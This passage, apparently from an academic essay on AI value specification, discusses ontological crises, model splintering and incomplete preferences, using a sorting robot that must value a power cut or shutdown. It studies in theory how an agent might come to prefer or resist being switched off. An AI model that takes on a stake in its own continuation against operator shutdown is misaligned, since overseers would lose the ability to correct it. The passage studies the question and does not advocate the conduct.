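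### Carrying a utility function into a new model

Sometimes an agent replaces its whole model instead of adding one outcome to it. Suppose an agent aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis and proposes a way to translate the old utilities into the new model.

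The method finds a map φ that gives, for each state s in the new model, a probability for each state s′ in the old one. The new utility is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′)

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the opposite direction. One can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there and translate the result back. If the pair of maps is good, the result nearly matches the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction and for sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, and uses a search program to look for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

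De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If the four old positions had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

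De Blanc derives these numbers from the structure of the two models by adding a premise, that a new state should have the value of the old states that behave most like it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the argument from utility theory that no valuation is privileged, because that argument doesn't include this premise. The premise is reasonable for a corridor that is slightly longer than expected, but it also means that a new state can never be better than the best old state or worse than the worst. With old utilities of 0 and 1, the method could give a power cut a utility of 0.5 but never −5 or 7, however different it was from the old outcomes.

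The method doesn't cover a permanent power cut, because both models must use the same set of sensor readings and produce one at every step, and an agent without power receives none. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt that becomes impractical for large models. The paper's open problems include how an agent should generalise when its utility function covers only some of the states in its model, which is very close to the sorting robot's situation.

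Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Orseau on interruptible agents, uses the term "model splintering" for cases where a more detailed model makes an old goal ambiguous. Armstrong keeps fixed the rewards in every situation the old model covered and looks at how many natural ways there are to extend them. Suppose the sorting robot has handled only red cubes and blue eggs, with a reward of 1 for putting a cube in the tray and 0 for an egg. A reward for redness fits this record, and so does a reward for being a cube. So does any mixture

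a × (red) + (1 − a) × (cube)

where each bracket is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. A red cube always scores 1 and a blue egg 0. A blue cube scores 1 − a, so it is worth −5 if a is 6, 0.5 if a is 0.5, and 7 if a is −6. Giving outcomes an internal structure therefore doesn't remove the freedom, as long as the old outcomes never separated the features.

Armstrong would exclude most of these mixtures as unnatural, since a reward of six times the redness minus five times the cubeness is a strange summary of the robot's task. The remaining simple candidates, redness alone and cubeness alone, still give the blue cube different values. Armstrong suggests that the agent should then ask a person or become more cautious. That seems sensible for a blue cube, but caution is harder to define for an operator's shutdown, because carrying on and shutting down could both be the cautious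 choice.

Translation and splintering also assume that something prompts the agent to reconsider its goal, but many trained agents never change the features in their models. When a robot with a fixed network sees a blue cube, it keeps computing outputs from that network, and the ambiguity may be apparent only to the people watching it.

### What the agent would endorse

An agent that reconsidered might reach a value it would endorse after learning all the relevant facts about power cuts. That value has some appeal as a standard because it reflects the agent's own values but not its ignorance. If a robot's network assigns 9 to a shutdown screen only because the screen is unfamiliar, 9 doesn't seem to be the robot's real valuation of being switched off.

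Learning facts isn't enough to produce a value. The robot could learn that a power cut stops the arm, saves electricity and leaves 30 parts in the tray, but it would still need a rule for turning these facts into a preference. None of the theories about growing lists of outcomes supplies a complete rule, and if the robot's designers add one, the result will depend on which one they add. If they train the robot on power cuts instead, the training changes its parameters, and a robot that learned about cuts through penalties would probably endorse a different value from one that learned through neutral examples. A simple policy network may be unable to reflect, in which case there may be no fact about what it would endorse.

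De Blanc points out that humans also go through ontological crises and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values. Such a study might give designers a good rule to copy, but the designers would still be choosing that rule, because the agent's earlier preferences would also be compatible with other rules.

### Making no comparison

The agent could also have no preference between a power cut and anything else. This would be the most faithful description of a robot whose training never compared them. Such an agent violates the completeness axiom, but Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without that axiom in 1962. In Thornley's proposal, the agent lacks preferences between trajectories of different lengths, which is an example of incompleteness that a designer might want.

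One way to model the robot is to let the utility u of the power cut be any number and have the robot prefer an option only if it is better for every u. Suppose one option has probability p of a power cut and its other outcomes contribute a to its expected utility, while a second option has probability q and contribution b. Their expected utilities are a + pu and b + qu. If p and q differ, a large enough positive or negative u can reverse the order, so the robot can rank two options only if they have the same probability of a power cut.

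In practice this would leave the robot with almost no preferences, because nearly every action slightly changes the risk of shutdown. Working faster might overload a circuit, and driving across the room might loosen a plug. The robot would need a further rule to choose between actions. Neutrality about shutdown is one such rule, since a neutral agent ignores changes in the probability of shutdown, but the missing comparisons alone don't imply neutrality.

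A few observed choices can restore many of the lost comparisons. Suppose that working faster raises the contribution of the other outcomes by 0.05 and the risk of a power cut by one percentage point. If u is the value of a power cut, working faster is better overall when 0.05 + 0.01u is above 0, so u must be above −5. The robot that accepted a 10% risk of a power cut to get a part off the floor showed only that u is above −9, so u could still be below −5. If it would also accept a 20% risk for an 80% chance of the tray, then 0.8 + 0.2u is above 0 and u is above −4. Working faster is then better, even though the exact value of u is still unknown.
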